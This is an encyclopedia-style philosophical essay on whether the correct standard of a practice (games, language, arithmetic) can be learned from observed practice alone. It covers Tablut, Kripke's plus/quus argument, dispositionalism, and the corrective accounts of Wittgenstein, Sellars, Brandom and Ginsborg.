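# Recovering a standard of correct performance from practice alone

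## What it means to learn a standard from practice alone

To recover a standard of correct performance from practice alone is to work out how an activity ought to go by watching people do it, or by joining in, without being told the rules first. A stranger watching two people play an unfamiliar board game faces a simple form of the problem. Nobody tells her the rules, and some of the moves she sees may be mistakes, so she may not be able to work out how to play correctly. Children learning their first language are in a similar position, and so are apprentices and immigrants. Philosophers have mostly discussed the problem in connection with language and rules, and computer scientists face it when they try to infer what people value from what they do.

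In 1732, the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus was in a situation close to the stranger's. On an expedition in Lapland, he saw the local Sami play Tablut, a game in which a king and eight soldiers try to break out through sixteen besiegers. He did not speak the players' language. According to Ashton (2010), in *Linnaeus's Game of Tablut*, he had to work out the game by induction, and his journal sets out the rules partly through examples of permissible moves.

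### What is usual and what is correct

A *practice* is a repeatable activity that people can do correctly or incorrectly, such as a game, a language, a ritual or a craft. Its *standard* is whatever determines which performances are correct, including ones that have never occurred. For example, a game may reach a position that no one has reached before, and some moves in it will still be legal and others not. A *slip* is a performance that departs from the standard its performer is following. A *correction* is a reaction that treats a performance as wrong, as when a player takes back a move, a speaker repeats a word properly or an onlooker objects.

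Counting how often each move occurs would not reliably give the stranger the standard. Suppose the game is chess. Pawns normally capture by moving diagonally onto an occupied square, but once in a long while she sees a pawn move diagonally onto an empty square, after which the player removes the enemy pawn that had been beside it. This is the *en passant* capture, legal only on the turn right after the enemy pawn has advanced two squares. Meanwhile, two beginners may castle out of check every evening, which the rules forbid. If she judged by frequency, she would take the *en passant* capture for a mistake and accept castling out of check as correct.

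People may also do something regularly without any standard requiring it. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, points out that even if everyone habitually brushes their teeth in the evening, it does not follow that a social norm requires it. A newcomer therefore has to see that a norm governs a behaviour and then infer which norm it is, two tasks that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) separates.

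She also can't judge a move by whether it felt right to the person who made it. Yamada describes someone who follows the rule to take a pill every six hours but takes one every five because her watch runs fast. Nothing seems wrong to her, but by the rule she is following, she is taking her pills too early. If a move were right whenever it seemed right to the performer, nobody could make a mistake without noticing it, and people do.

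### Conforming to a rule and following it

The pill-taker follows a rule without conforming to it, but people also constantly conform to rules they aren't following. Yamada observes that every action conforms to infinitely many rules, since it fits every rule of the form "if C, do A", where A is the action and C is any condition that happens to be true. A man who raises his hand on a wet Tuesday conforms to the rule to raise it on Tuesdays and to the rule to raise it when it rains. Someone who sweats in the heat conforms to the rule "sweat when hot", but nobody *follows* that rule, because following a rule requires that it guide the behaviour and so help to explain it.

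A person can slip only when following a standard. Yamada gives the example of a man who checks his alarm clock every night before he sleeps. If he forgets one evening, the omission is notable, but it would not be for someone without the habit. Similarly, a toddler pushing chess pieces around makes many illegal moves, but these are not slips because the toddler is not following the rules of chess.

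A single performance does not show which rule, if any, a person is following. In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Ryle (1949) imagines a boy who knows nothing of chess and happens to make a permitted move with his knight. The move may look the same as one made in knowledge of the rules. Ryle therefore looks at *dispositions*, meaning what an agent would do in a range of circumstances, whether or not they arise. To decide whether a soldier hit the bull's eye by luck or skill, he considers the soldier's later shots, his past record, what he would do if the wind strengthened, and the advice he gives his neighbour. For Ryle, even reliable success is not enough to show skill. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but neither is trying to get anything right. A skilled person applies criteria as well as satisfying them, and is ready to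 detect and correct lapses.

In *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you*, Stout draws a similar distinction by asking what happens when the rule changes. If physicists wrote a different rule for rusting into their science, iron would still rust in moist air exactly as before. A rational agent responds to the rules themselves, so its behaviour changes when they do. This suggests that the stranger could get the players to adopt a new rule and see whether their play changes. The experiment is of limited help because she would have to know what the players had agreed to, which is the kind of thing she is trying to find out. She can observe only their moves, which conform to far more rules than the players are following.

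### What makes a move correct, and how anyone could know

The *constitutive question* is what makes a performance correct, and the *epistemic question* is how a learner can find out which performances are correct. People easily confuse the two, and the later history of Tablut shows why they should not.

Linnaeus recorded in Latin that a piece caught between two enemies is removed from the board, and added *item Rex*, "likewise the king". In 1811 his English translator, J. E. Smith, turned this into an exception, so that the king could not be captured this way. The game historian H. J. R. Murray relied on Smith's version for his 1913 reconstruction, in which four attackers must surround the king, and later historians relied on Murray. In the resulting game, the king's side almost always wins. Ashton went back to the Latin and restored the rule that two attackers can capture the king, except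 when he is on or next to his throne.

The lopsidedness was evidence that the four-man rule was wrong, but what made it wrong had to be something about the people who played Tablut in 1732, such as what they accepted, what they objected to, or what they were trying to achieve. It was not very strong evidence, since other historians had corrected the same imbalance by forbidding the king to help capture enemy pieces, and a game can be lopsided by design. Crist, Piette and colleagues (2026) note in *Ludus Coriovalli* that in the Italian *gioco dell'orso*, the players switch roles between rounds and compete to last longest before being blocked. Still, a historian could use the imbalance as evidence about the rules without having a theory of what correctness in a game consists of.

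The historian could also know what fixed the rules of Tablut without knowing what the rules were. Suppose she is certain that the players' shared acceptance fixed them, which answers the constitutive question. She may still not know how many men it took to capture the king, because the players are long dead and Linnaeus's Latin is full of cryptic abbreviations.

As Yamada says, it is trivial to say what conforms to a rule once the rule has been specified. Someone conforms to "if C, do A" just in case they do A if C. The hard part of the constitutive question is saying what makes this rule the one these players are following, rather than some other rule that agrees with it so far. Saul Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and an invented rival, "quus", is constitutive, although it is easily mistaken for a complaint about insufficient evidence.

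### Four things "practice alone" can mean

A learner has very little to work with when the only material is a *bare record*, a list of performances with no labels saying which were correct and no sign of how anyone reacted to them. An example is a box of old game scores in which nobody has marked the errors. Crist and colleagues had even less. They studied a limestone slab from the Roman town of Coriovallum, now Heerlen in the Netherlands, with incised lines that match no known game board and are worn smooth in places. They had two computer players compete under 130 combinations of board and rules, for 1,000 rounds each, and looked for combinations that concentrated movement where the stone is worn. The nine that did were all blocking games, in which one side tries to trap the other.

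Much of this result came from the researchers' choices rather than from the scratches on the rock. They took the candidate rules from European games documented in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so the wear could only narrow down that list. The simulated players also aimed at the best move, whereas people, as Crist and colleagues acknowledge, play for fun as well. The researchers also allow that other games might have left the same wear.

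A second kind of material is a record that includes corrections. If the stranger watches the players through a window, she can see them take back moves, wince and argue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts behaviour from disapproving body language and open criticism to gossip, ostracism and violence as enforcement of a norm. A list of moves leaves out this evidence. But she has to wait for the players to make the mistakes that interest her, and competent players may never make them.

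Someone who takes part in a practice and is corrected can test what is allowed instead of waiting for an example. Ryle describes a boy who learns chess without ever hearing or reading a rule, by watching others play and noticing which of his own moves they allow and which they reject. He can try a move that no sensible player would make and find out whether it is allowed. He eventually plays correctly and protests when his opponent does not, though he may be unable to state a single rule.

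Two accounts of how children learn to speak also differ over whether the child mainly watches or takes part. Wittgenstein (1953) opens *Philosophical Investigations* with Augustine's recollection of learning words by watching his elders, who named things and moved towards them, and whose faces and tones of voice showed what they wanted. Wittgenstein then imagines a simpler language, in which a builder calls out "slab" or "beam" and an assistant brings the right stone. Children learn this language by taking part, as adults train them to act on the words and react to the words of others, rather than explaining the words to them. Pointing at a slab and saying "slab" is part of the training, but Wittgenstein insists that the same pointing, combined with different training, would have produced a quite different understanding of the word.

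Finally, a learner can take part and see what succeeds, which requires no other person. Ryle mentions Izaak Walton, the seventeenth-century writer on fishing, who could tell from the catch when he and others had angled effectively and when they had not, and drew his maxims from the difference. A marksman whose shots get closer to the bull's eye is learning in the same way. Success helps only where it bears on the kind of correctness in question. Losing at chess can teach a player that her moves were weak, but not that they were illegal.

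Much of the disagreement over whether practice is enough comes from mixing up these four situations. Ryle is right that a boy can learn chess without anyone stating the rules, and a sceptic is right that countless rules would fit a list of moves. The cases differ because the boy gets other people's reactions to moves he chooses, while the list contains no reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that children acquire a great deal of what they know about norms without deliberate teaching. But they do so among people who frown, object and laugh at them, so their success is no evidence that anyone could learn norms from a record without such reactions.

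### Conventions and results

The kind of standard being learned also matters. In chess the standard is conventional. Wittgenstein remarked that one cannot tell whether a piece of wood is a pawn by looking at it, because a pawn is the sum of the rules for its moves (quoted in Gustafsson 2014). He thought words were similar, with grammar in place of the rules of chess. If players everywhere came to accept a different move for the knight, either that would become how the knight moves or they would be playing a new game under the old name.

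In archery and baking, whether someone has performed well depends on the result. Stout's example of a natural process is a soufflé that collapses because someone opened the oven door at the wrong time. It would still collapse if every cook in town opened the door at that moment and approved of the others for doing so. A whole community can therefore be wrong about baking for generations, but it is much harder to see how it could be wrong for that long about how the knight moves in its own game of chess.

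Most real practices have standards that depend partly on convention and partly on results. In chess, convention determines which moves are legal, but a move is strong if it helps the player win. Archers have to hit a physical target, but people chose its distance and how many points each hit earns. Someone watching a ceremony for rain may not know whether the participants would count it as properly performed if no rain came. Until she knows that, she can't tell whether to learn the standard from the elders' reactions or from whether it rains.

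Philosophers have taken four main positions on whether anyone can recover a standard from practice. Sceptics hold that any record of practice fits many standards and that nothing in the record singles out one. A second group, starting from a remark by Wittgenstein about watching a game, finds the standard in the corrections that participants make. A third group counts a performance as correct if it serves the purpose of the practice. A fourth group points to the learner, whose built-in biases, teaching and memory rule out most of the standards that the record would allow.

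## The sceptical view that any record of practice fits many standards

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument for the sceptical position in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as an argument he had found in Wittgenstein, without endorsing it. His main example is addition, a practice in which the correct way to continue seems hardest to doubt.

### Plus and quus

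Nobody has added more than a finite number of pairs of numbers, so for each of us there are numbers larger than any we have ever added. Suppose that a woman called Jones has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. In Kripke's story, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out in detail, a sceptic then tells her that she should have answered 5. He agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. His claim is that in the past she used "plus" for a different operation, *quus*:

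x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise, x quus y = 5.

Every sum Jones has done comes out the same under both rules. For example, 12 plus 10 is 22, and so is 12 quus 10. If she meant plus, the correct answer to the new question is 125, but if she meant quus, it is 5. The sceptic admits that his suggestion that she meant quus is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, he says, some fact about Jones must make it false, and he asks her to name that fact.

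Quus is an example of a *gerrymandered rule*, a contrived rule that agrees with every observed case and departs from the expected rule elsewhere. Anyone can make one up for any practice. Suppose the stranger has watched only chess games of 150 moves or fewer. These games fit the rule that bishops move diagonally, but they also fit the rule that bishops move diagonally for the first 150 moves and like rooks after that. A longer game would rule out the second rule, but not a similar one in which the change comes at move 200.

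Jones will probably protest that she learned to add by a procedure, not by generalising from examples. To add x and y, she was taught to count out x marbles in one heap and y in another, push the heaps together and count the lot. The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant *quount*, which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any heap made by joining two others, one of which held 57 marbles or more. Jones has never counted a heap like that, so her past counting fits both meanings. If she explains "count" by a further instruction, he can reinterpret that one too, and she can't go on explaining forever. Kripke's sceptic responds similarly to the suggestions that Jones had a mental image of adding, or a special feeling of meaning plus. An image or a feeling doesn't determine what to do with 68 and 57 any more than her past sums do.

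### Doubt about meaning and doubt about induction

The sceptical view may sound like the familiar complaint that past cases never prove anything about future ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had already devised a puzzle of that kind, using the invented word *grue*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) defines an object as grue if it is green before some specified time t and blue thereafter. Until t, every emerald examined is both green and grue. People take these emeralds as a reason to expect that the next one, examined after t, will be green. It is hard to say why the same emeralds are not an equally good reason to expect that it will be grue, and therefore blue.

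*Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* points out that Kripke himself drew analogies between the sceptic's argument and Goodman's work, but the two puzzles are about different things. A teaching handout, *Meaning and Rule-Following*, compares the question of why the inference to green emeralds is better than the inference to grue ones with the question of whether you can be sure that you mean green, and not grue, by "green". The second question is Kripke's. People could wait until t and look at the emeralds, but waiting would not settle what Jones meant. If she answers 125 again tomorrow, either she meant plus and got it right, or she meant quus and made a slip.

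The sceptic allows Jones flawless arithmetic and a perfect memory of everything she has done and thought, and he lets her cite any fact about her mind or behaviour. If she still can't find a fact that makes it true that she meant plus, he concludes that there isn't one. He asks about what she meant in the past only because he needs words with a settled present meaning to state his challenge. Once he has shown that no fact made it true that she meant plus yesterday, the same reasoning applies to what she means today.

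The sceptic is therefore asking the constitutive question of what makes plus Jones's rule, but the answer also matters to someone trying to learn a practice by watching. If the sceptic is right, an observer who tries to work out Jones's rule from her answers is looking for something that does not exist. Even if the sceptic is wrong, the observer may not find the rule, because what makes it plus might be a fact about Jones's brain that a list of her sums would not reveal.

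### Whether dispositions fix the rule

A natural reply is that Jones meant plus because, even when she had never added a number larger than 56, she would have answered 125 if someone had asked her for 68 + 57. *Dispositionalism* is the view that what people mean by a word, or which rule they are following, consists in how they are disposed to respond. It seems to rule out quus immediately, and it suggests that an observer could find out what Jones means by asking her the question. Kripke raised three objections to it.

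The first is that Jones's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give any answer when asked to add them. The sceptic can therefore suggest that she means *skaddition*, which gives the sum of any numbers small enough for her to be disposed to add, and 5 for all others. Every answer she would ever give fits skaddition as well as addition.

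In one sense, finite things can have unlimited dispositions. Yamada mentions a sugar cube, which would dissolve in a glass of water in Los Angeles, Bucharest, Shanghai and so on without end. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn similarly pointed out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps Jones is disposed in the same extended sense to give the sum of numbers that she can't reach. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would still be an ordinary glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to do the longest sums. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say that this gives her the potential to be world champion. Yamada concedes that nobody can follow the rule for adding very large numbers, such as those whose numerals would run the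 length of the Great Wall of China in ten-point type. But he thinks we can follow it for smaller numbers, and that it would be a mistake to infer from our limits that we do not understand addition.

Finitude is an awkward problem for a theory of meaning, but it should not much worry someone learning a practice. Addition and skaddition differ only on sums that nobody can do, so a learner who can't tell them apart will still be right about every sum she can attempt.

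Kripke's second objection, which is about error, matters much more to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. Most people would say that Smith means addition and is bad at it. But if he means whatever operation he is disposed to perform, then he means something like addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. On this view, no one could be wrong to give an answer they were disposed to give.

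The possibility of error also makes asking Jones the question less decisive than it seemed. If nobody tells the observer which answers are slips, she can't strictly exclude even a rule that conflicts with some of Jones's answers, because those answers might be slips. Kripke's sceptic argues this way when Jones says 125, claiming that Jones has become confused and forgotten to quadd.

The third objection is that a disposition concerns what Jones *will* say, whereas what she meant bears on what she *should* say. This objection is weaker than it looks, though Kripke thought that nearly all the others came down to it. Yamada imagines an SS officer who follows a rule to kill any Jew he sees. If he lets someone live, he has broken his rule, but it does not follow that he failed to do something he ought to have done. A rule sets a condition for following it successfully, but it need not create an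 obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a seminar in 2021 that he had only ever had a conditional "should" in mind, namely that if Jones wants to keep to what she meant before, she should say 125. A dispositionalist can accept that, provided he can distinguish correct answers from mistakes, which is the problem of error again.

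Most dispositionalists try to solve this problem by counting only the dispositions that people have in good conditions. Jones might give one answer when she is rested and sober and another when she is tired and drunk. In *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, Berg (2025) takes up Andrea Guardo's question about such cases: why do the sober dispositions determine what she means, rather than the drunk ones? It would be circular to reply that she gets her sums right when she is sober, because the theory is supposed to explain what it is to get them right.

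Appealing to ideal conditions, in which Jones has unlimited time and extra brain capacity, is no easier. Kripke pointed out that we have no idea what someone with such a brain would do. She might go mad, or start to quadd. Stipulating that in ideal conditions she would carry out her intentions guarantees that she would give the sum if she intended to add, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's question of what makes it the case that she intended to add.

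### Later defences of dispositionalism

Yamada rejects an assumption behind the problem of error, that following a rule would have to be a disposition to conform to it. As a first attempt, he suggests that someone follows the rule "if C, do A" if they would do A whenever it seemed to them that C. On this account, the woman whose watch runs fast is following her six-hour rule, because she takes a pill whenever it seems to her that six hours have passed. A theory based on dispositions can therefore allow for people being wrong about their circumstances, without describing any ideal conditions. Yamada does not think this version is adequate, and it would not help with Smith, who sees "19 + 19" correctly and writes down 28.

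Jared Warren (2020), whose account Berg treats as representative of recent dispositionalism, tries to specify good conditions without mentioning meaning or correctness. He counts a situation as normal if nothing is interfering with Jones's general cognitive functioning. Jones means addition if she would give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and if the proportion of other answers would approach zero as she made more attempts. She can therefore mean addition even if she answers wrongly when drunk or makes occasional blunders. To cover large numbers, Warren treats the disposition to do a long sum as a composite of simpler dispositions.

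Berg asks how we can tell what counts as interference. Jones would answer differently if there were no oxygen, but nobody thinks that oxygen interferes with her arithmetic. Warren replies that human minds evolved in an atmosphere that contained oxygen. Berg is not sure how persuasive this is, but his more serious objection concerns the proportion of answers that depart from a rule. He describes a rule by which one quadds on every prime-numbered attempt and adds on the rest. If Jones always gives the sum of 68 and 57, she departs from this rule on attempts 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. But primes make up a quarter of the first hundred numbers and less than 8 per cent of the first million, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. By Warren's test of stability, then, Jones follows Berg's rule as well as she follows addition.

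Smith is also a problem for Warren if Smith forgets to carry even when rested and sober. His answers would then be as stable as anyone's, so Warren would have to say that Smith means a different operation and performs it perfectly. Perhaps Warren could accept this, but he would then also have to say that no clear-headed person can make the same mistake consistently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more general objection that someone could have exactly Jones's dispositions while meaning some quus-like operation and always getting it wrong. There are infinitely many such operations, and it is hard to see how a description of normal situations could exclude them all without mentioning that Jones means addition. Warren might reply that her dispositions make it the case that she means addition without having to be logically incompatible with every alternative. That seems fair,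 but he would still have to explain why they make her mean addition rather than something else.

Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, concedes that finitude and error refute the version of dispositionalism that Kripke attacked. He thinks it was never plausible that meaning plus consists in being disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, just as it is not plausible that nobody means prime by "prime" unless they are disposed to say, of every number, whether it is prime. He looks instead for a disposition to do something very easy, and works out the example of the concept *and* in detail. If you have this concept, are considering whether to infer that snow is white from the premise that snow is white and grass is green, and have no reason not to, you will make the inference immediately. You will also be ready to infer the combined statement from its two parts.

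For addition, Båve tentatively suggests the inference that if there are m things of one kind and n of another, and nothing belongs to both kinds, then there are m + n things in all. If being ready to make this inference is what matters, Smith may mean addition after all. He would agree that 19 apples and 19 pears make 19 + 19 pieces of fruit, so he is making a mistake when he then says there are 28, even though he makes it every time.

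Båve's theory handles error better than Warren's account because it separates the few things Jones must be disposed to do from the many she may do badly. It works only if some inferences are so simple that people who have the concept hardly ever get them wrong. To use it, an observer would also need to know which of Jones's inferences give "plus" its meaning and which merely use it, and she could not learn this from a list of Jones's answers.

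Hannah Ginsborg holds that someone means something by a word if they are disposed to apply it in certain circumstances and also take their applications to be appropriate, without having to consult any rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pattern in what a person finds appropriate also fits more than one rule.

Other philosophers think it was a mistake to try to explain meaning in terms of anything more basic. John McDowell argued that the regress of instructions arises only if we assume that understanding an instruction always involves interpreting it. Kripke considered the idea that meaning plus is a primitive state and called it desperate, though perhaps irrefutable. Even if the idea is true, an observer who knew that Jones was in some primitive state of meaning something would still have to work out from Jones's behaviour which state it was.

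### Agreement within a community

Kripke did not think we could accept the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word. He attributed to Wittgenstein a *sceptical solution*, which accepts that no fact about Jones makes it true that she means plus, but denies that we ever needed one. It asks instead when people are entitled to say "Jones means plus", and what use it is to them. They are entitled to say it if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and if her wrong answers are understandable, like an error in carrying, rather than bizarre, like 5 for 68 + 57. Saying it is useful because people depend on one another to go on in the same way, as a customer who hands over a slip marked "five red apples" depends on the grocer to count as she does.

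The community also makes error possible. Kripke thinks that if Jones had lived alone from birth, there would be no difference between an answer that was right and one that seemed right to her. In a community, other people can disagree with her, however confident she is.

Blackburn objected that a community is no better off than an individual. Its members together have only finitely many dispositions, which fit skaddition as well as they fit addition. If Jones's dispositions are too limited to determine what she means, adding her neighbours' will not help. If it was a problem that whatever seems right to Jones would be right, the same should be true of whatever seems right to everybody, since a community in which everyone forgot to carry would have no one to correct it.

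A defender of the sceptical solution can say that Blackburn has misunderstood it. People simply do respond in similar ways, and this agreement entitles them to say certain things about each other, but it is not supposed to determine what anyone means. The sceptic can then challenge the practice of saying these things. "Say that Jones means plus only when her answers agree with ours" is itself a rule, and he can ask what makes it the rule that people are following, rather than a gerrymandered rule that has agreed with it so far. Boghossian and others conclude that the solution is incoherent, because it gives up the notion of complying with a rule but still relies on it.

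*A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* goes further and denies that there are criteria of correctness for the use of words. It holds that people can communicate without them, and that we should think of meaning as agreement in dispositions or, for a speaker on her own, as stable dispositions. On this view a learner could still find out how people behave and act as they do, but there would be no standard for her to recover.

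### What the argument shows about a bare record

The first part of Kripke's argument, about Jones's past sums, is very hard to resist. Any finite list of performances fits indefinitely many rules, and extending the list eliminates only those that conflict with the new cases. Someone with a box of old game scores is in a worse position, because the scores may include mistakes, so she also has to consider rules that some of the recorded moves would break. Even a complete list of every game ever played would not show which moves were mistakes.

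The second part, that nothing else about Jones could settle the matter either, is much less secure. Kripke argued for it by rejecting at least ten candidates, so a single one that he overlooked or dismissed too quickly would overturn it, and Båve may have found one. The Wittgenstein scholars G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker thought that the conclusion that no one means anything refutes itself, so the argument must contain a flaw, whether or not anyone has found it.

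Several rules can also fit a record without being equally reasonable to believe. Plus may be a better guess than quus because it is simpler or more natural, though the record itself could not show this.

An observer who can ask questions as well as read a list can choose questions for which two candidate rules give different answers. She can't do this for every possible rule, and she still has to decide whether a surprising answer was a slip. That decision is easier if she can see how people react to the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models, computer systems that learn from large amounts of text. It contrasts a speaker, whom other people continually correct, with a model taking a standard test, which is a fixed record of earlier judgements.

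Suppose Jones says 5, hesitates, and changes her answer to 125. A sceptic could find a contrived rule that fits her corrections as well as her answers. But seeing her change her mind would give an observer a reason to discount the 5, and a list of sums would not.

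## The view that corrections within a practice reveal its standard

Wittgenstein thought that an observer could use reactions like Jones's change of mind to learn the rules of a game. In section 54 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he lists some ways a game can have a definite rule. A teacher may tell learners the rule, or players may consult it as they play. But sometimes nobody states the rule or writes it down, and people learn the game by watching others. He thinks we still say that such a game has rules because an observer can infer them from the play, as if they were natural laws governing it.

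He immediately asks how this observer distinguishes mistakes from correct play. He answers that players behave in characteristic ways when they make mistakes, and compares this to the way people correct a slip of the tongue. A speaker might break off, shake her head and say a similar word more firmly. He says we could recognise that she was correcting herself even if we did not know her language.

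An example from a few pages earlier shows why the observer needs such signs. People describe rows of coloured squares by calling out "R" for red, "B" for black and so on. An observer who has only a list of squares and calls might conclude that "R" means red because people always call it out when they see a red square. If someone then calls out "R" at a black square, the call counts against her conclusion, and nothing in the list marks it as a mistake. Wittgenstein mentions other evidence that might help, such as how people learned the words, or a table of colours they consult to settle disputes. A speaker who says "R", winces and says "B" also gives the observer a reason to set the "R" aside, even if she doesn't yet know what either word means.

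A correction does not show what was wrong, however. A chess player may take back a move because it was illegal or because it would have lost her queen, so the value of retracted moves as evidence of the rules depends partly on how often players take back legal ones. A speaker may replace "fat" with "stout" only to be polite. The observer also has to recognise corrections. According to Wittgenstein, an explorer would have to rely on "the common behaviour of mankind" to interpret an unfamiliar language. She would struggle if its speakers reversed the usual reactions to being right and wrong.

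Corrections are also of little use unless most performances are regular. Wittgenstein imagines people who seem to talk as they go about their ordinary lives, but whose sounds have no regular connection with what they do. Their activities still become confused if someone gags them. He says there is not enough regularity here to call it a language. Watching these people wince and repeat themselves would presumably not help anyone learn to talk as they do.

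Section 54 answers the epistemic question. It does not imply that corrections make moves wrong, and a slip of the tongue is presumably a slip even if the speaker never notices it. Several later philosophers went further and made people's reactions part of the answer to the constitutive question, largely because Wittgenstein had undermined the more obvious answer that people know what a rule requires by interpreting it.

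### The regress of interpretations

In section 198, Wittgenstein considers a signpost. Suppose a walker turns right at one that points right. If a questioner asks why that was correct, she could cite the rule that one should go where the pointed end points. But the questioner could interpret this rule strangely too, perhaps by taking "points" to mean one thing on weekdays and the opposite on Sundays. If she adds an instruction to exclude that reading, he can reinterpret the instruction, just as Kripke's sceptic reinterpreted Jones's explanation of "count". Each interpretation is itself another sign, which someone could interpret in different ways.

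Section 201 states the resulting paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because any action fits the rule on some interpretation. Any action would also conflict with the rule on some interpretation, so it would make no sense to talk of fitting the rule or conflicting with it. Kripke built his sceptic's argument around this paradox, but Wittgenstein goes on to say that it rests on a misunderstanding. If following a rule always required interpreting it, nobody could ever follow one, because every interpretation would need another. Wittgenstein takes it for granted that people do follow rules, so he concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, which people show when they obey the rule or go against it in actual cases. A sceptic could agree that the regress would make rule-following impossible and conclude instead that nobody follows rules.

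Wittgenstein first suggests that the walker's training to react to signposts in this way connects the signpost to her turning right. An imagined critic objects that this explains only what caused her to turn right, not what going by a signpost consists in. Wittgenstein replies that a person goes by a signpost only if there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. When he says in section 202 that obeying a rule is a practice, he is partly making this point and partly insisting that obeying a rule is something people do, which is different from thinking that they are obeying it.

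Wittgenstein illustrates the need for a custom with two people from a tribe that has no games. If they sat at a board and went through the moves of a chess game, we would say they were playing chess. But suppose they instead yelled and stamped their feet in a way that someone could translate, move by move, into a game of chess. Wittgenstein asks what right we would have to say they were playing a game. With enough ingenuity, one could probably translate all sorts of behaviour into chess, so the existence of a translation shows very little. He says the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the everyday practice of playing it connect an intention to play chess with the rules of chess.

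In section 202, Wittgenstein also says that nobody can obey a rule "privately". Philosophers disagree about whether this rules out rule-following by someone who has always lived alone, or only cases like his later example of a diarist recording a sensation that nobody else could know about.

### Learners who are trained by people who know the rule

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars worried about a similar regress in language learning. If children learned to speak by obeying the rules of their language, they would first have to understand statements of those rules, which would already require a language. His solution was that someone has to understand the rule, but not necessarily the person whose behaviour it shapes.

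Peregrin explains in *Inferentialism naturalized* that Sellars distinguished between an *ought-to-do*, an instruction to act that the agent must be able to understand, and an *ought-to-be*, a claim that some state of affairs is desirable. "Dogs ought not to beg at the table" is an ought-to-be. Dogs don't understand it, but it gives their owners something to do, because if a state of affairs ought to exist and some action would bring it about, one should perform that action. Similarly, adult speakers think that children ought to call red things "red", so they train children to do it.

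At first the child merely conforms to the rule, but unlike the boy who happens to move his knight correctly, she does not conform by accident. She says "red" because adults who know the rule encouraged her when she was right and corrected her when she was wrong. The rule therefore helps to explain what she does, even though she does not understand it. Sellars called this *pattern-governed behaviour*. Peregrin emphasises the next stage, in which the child sees for herself that things ought to be this way and starts to correct others.

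On this account, corrections pass the standard from one generation to the next. But the account doesn't explain how the first generation got the standard, because it always requires a trainer who already knows the rule. Peregrin suggests, as a hypothesis to investigate, that people became rule-followers because they had evolved a tendency to approve or disapprove of what others did, and that an understanding of norms developed in stages from emotional reactions.

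### Brandom on explicit rules and regularities

Robert Brandom, who developed many of Sellars's ideas, argued in *Making It Explicit* (1994) against two views of what makes a performance correct. One is *regulism*, his name for the view that a performance is correct if it conforms to an explicit rule. He objects that this leads to Wittgenstein's regress. People can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, so they would need another rule for applying it, and so on. People must therefore observe some norms without having stated them.

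The other view, *regularism*, is that a performance is correct if it fits the pattern of what people regularly do. Brandom replies that any series of performances fits many patterns. When the beginners castle out of check, they break the pattern "nobody castles out of check" but fit "nobody castles out of check except these two". Whatever someone does next will fit some pattern, so a regularist can call it a mistake only by deciding which pattern matters, and the performances don't determine which one does.

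Brandom therefore starts with people treating performances as correct or incorrect. In the simplest cases, they do this by rewarding or punishing each other. He imagines a community whose members may enter a certain hut only after showing a leaf from the right kind of tree, and where anyone who enters without one is beaten by the others. A stranger could learn a good deal about this norm from the beatings. But the community might punish offenders by withdrawing their permission to attend a festival. Nothing has to happen to an offender who stays at home, so a stranger would notice the punishment only if she already understood the norms about festivals.

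Brandom thinks a performance is wrong if it would be *correct* to treat it as wrong. The fact that people punish it is not enough, because they may punish the wrong person or punish someone for nothing. He accepts that this explains one norm by means of another, so that it is "norms all the way down", a phrase many of his readers have picked up.

*Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls the chapter containing these arguments one of the most unsatisfactory in the book. It describes Brandom's aim as showing that a theory of meaning can treat the concept of a social norm as primitive. This seems reasonable for explaining meaning, which was Brandom's main concern. But his account does not explain what correctness is by pointing to corrections, because it relies on the idea of a *correct* correction.

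### Ginsborg's primitive normativity

Sellars and Brandom say more about the people doing the correcting than about what goes on in a learner who has not yet grasped the rule. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, describes a child who cannot add but has learned to count by twos by listening to others and responding to their encouragement and correction. After counting up to 40, she confidently says "42", and someone asks whether she should have said "43". She may not know what saying "42" after "40" has in common with saying "40" after "38", so she can't justify her answer. But Ginsborg thinks it is plausible that she would insist that 42 was right, because it "came next" or "belonged" there. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness *primitive normativity*, because it does not depend on conforming to a rule that one has already recognised.

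Ginsborg compares the child to a parrot that has learned to say "green". Suppose the objects used in its training were all green, opaque and inedible. The parrot will typically go on to say "green" when it sees a green apple or a translucent green cup. Its training did not favour this response over saying "green" only for things that are green, opaque and inedible, so its innate tendencies must explain why it responds as it does. Ginsborg thinks the same is true of the child. The child's training explains why she recites these numbers at all, but human nature leads her to say "42" after "40" when she has not memorised it. Unlike the parrot, she also takes what she is doing to be appropriate, but this does not explain why she says "42", since her natural tendency is enough for that.

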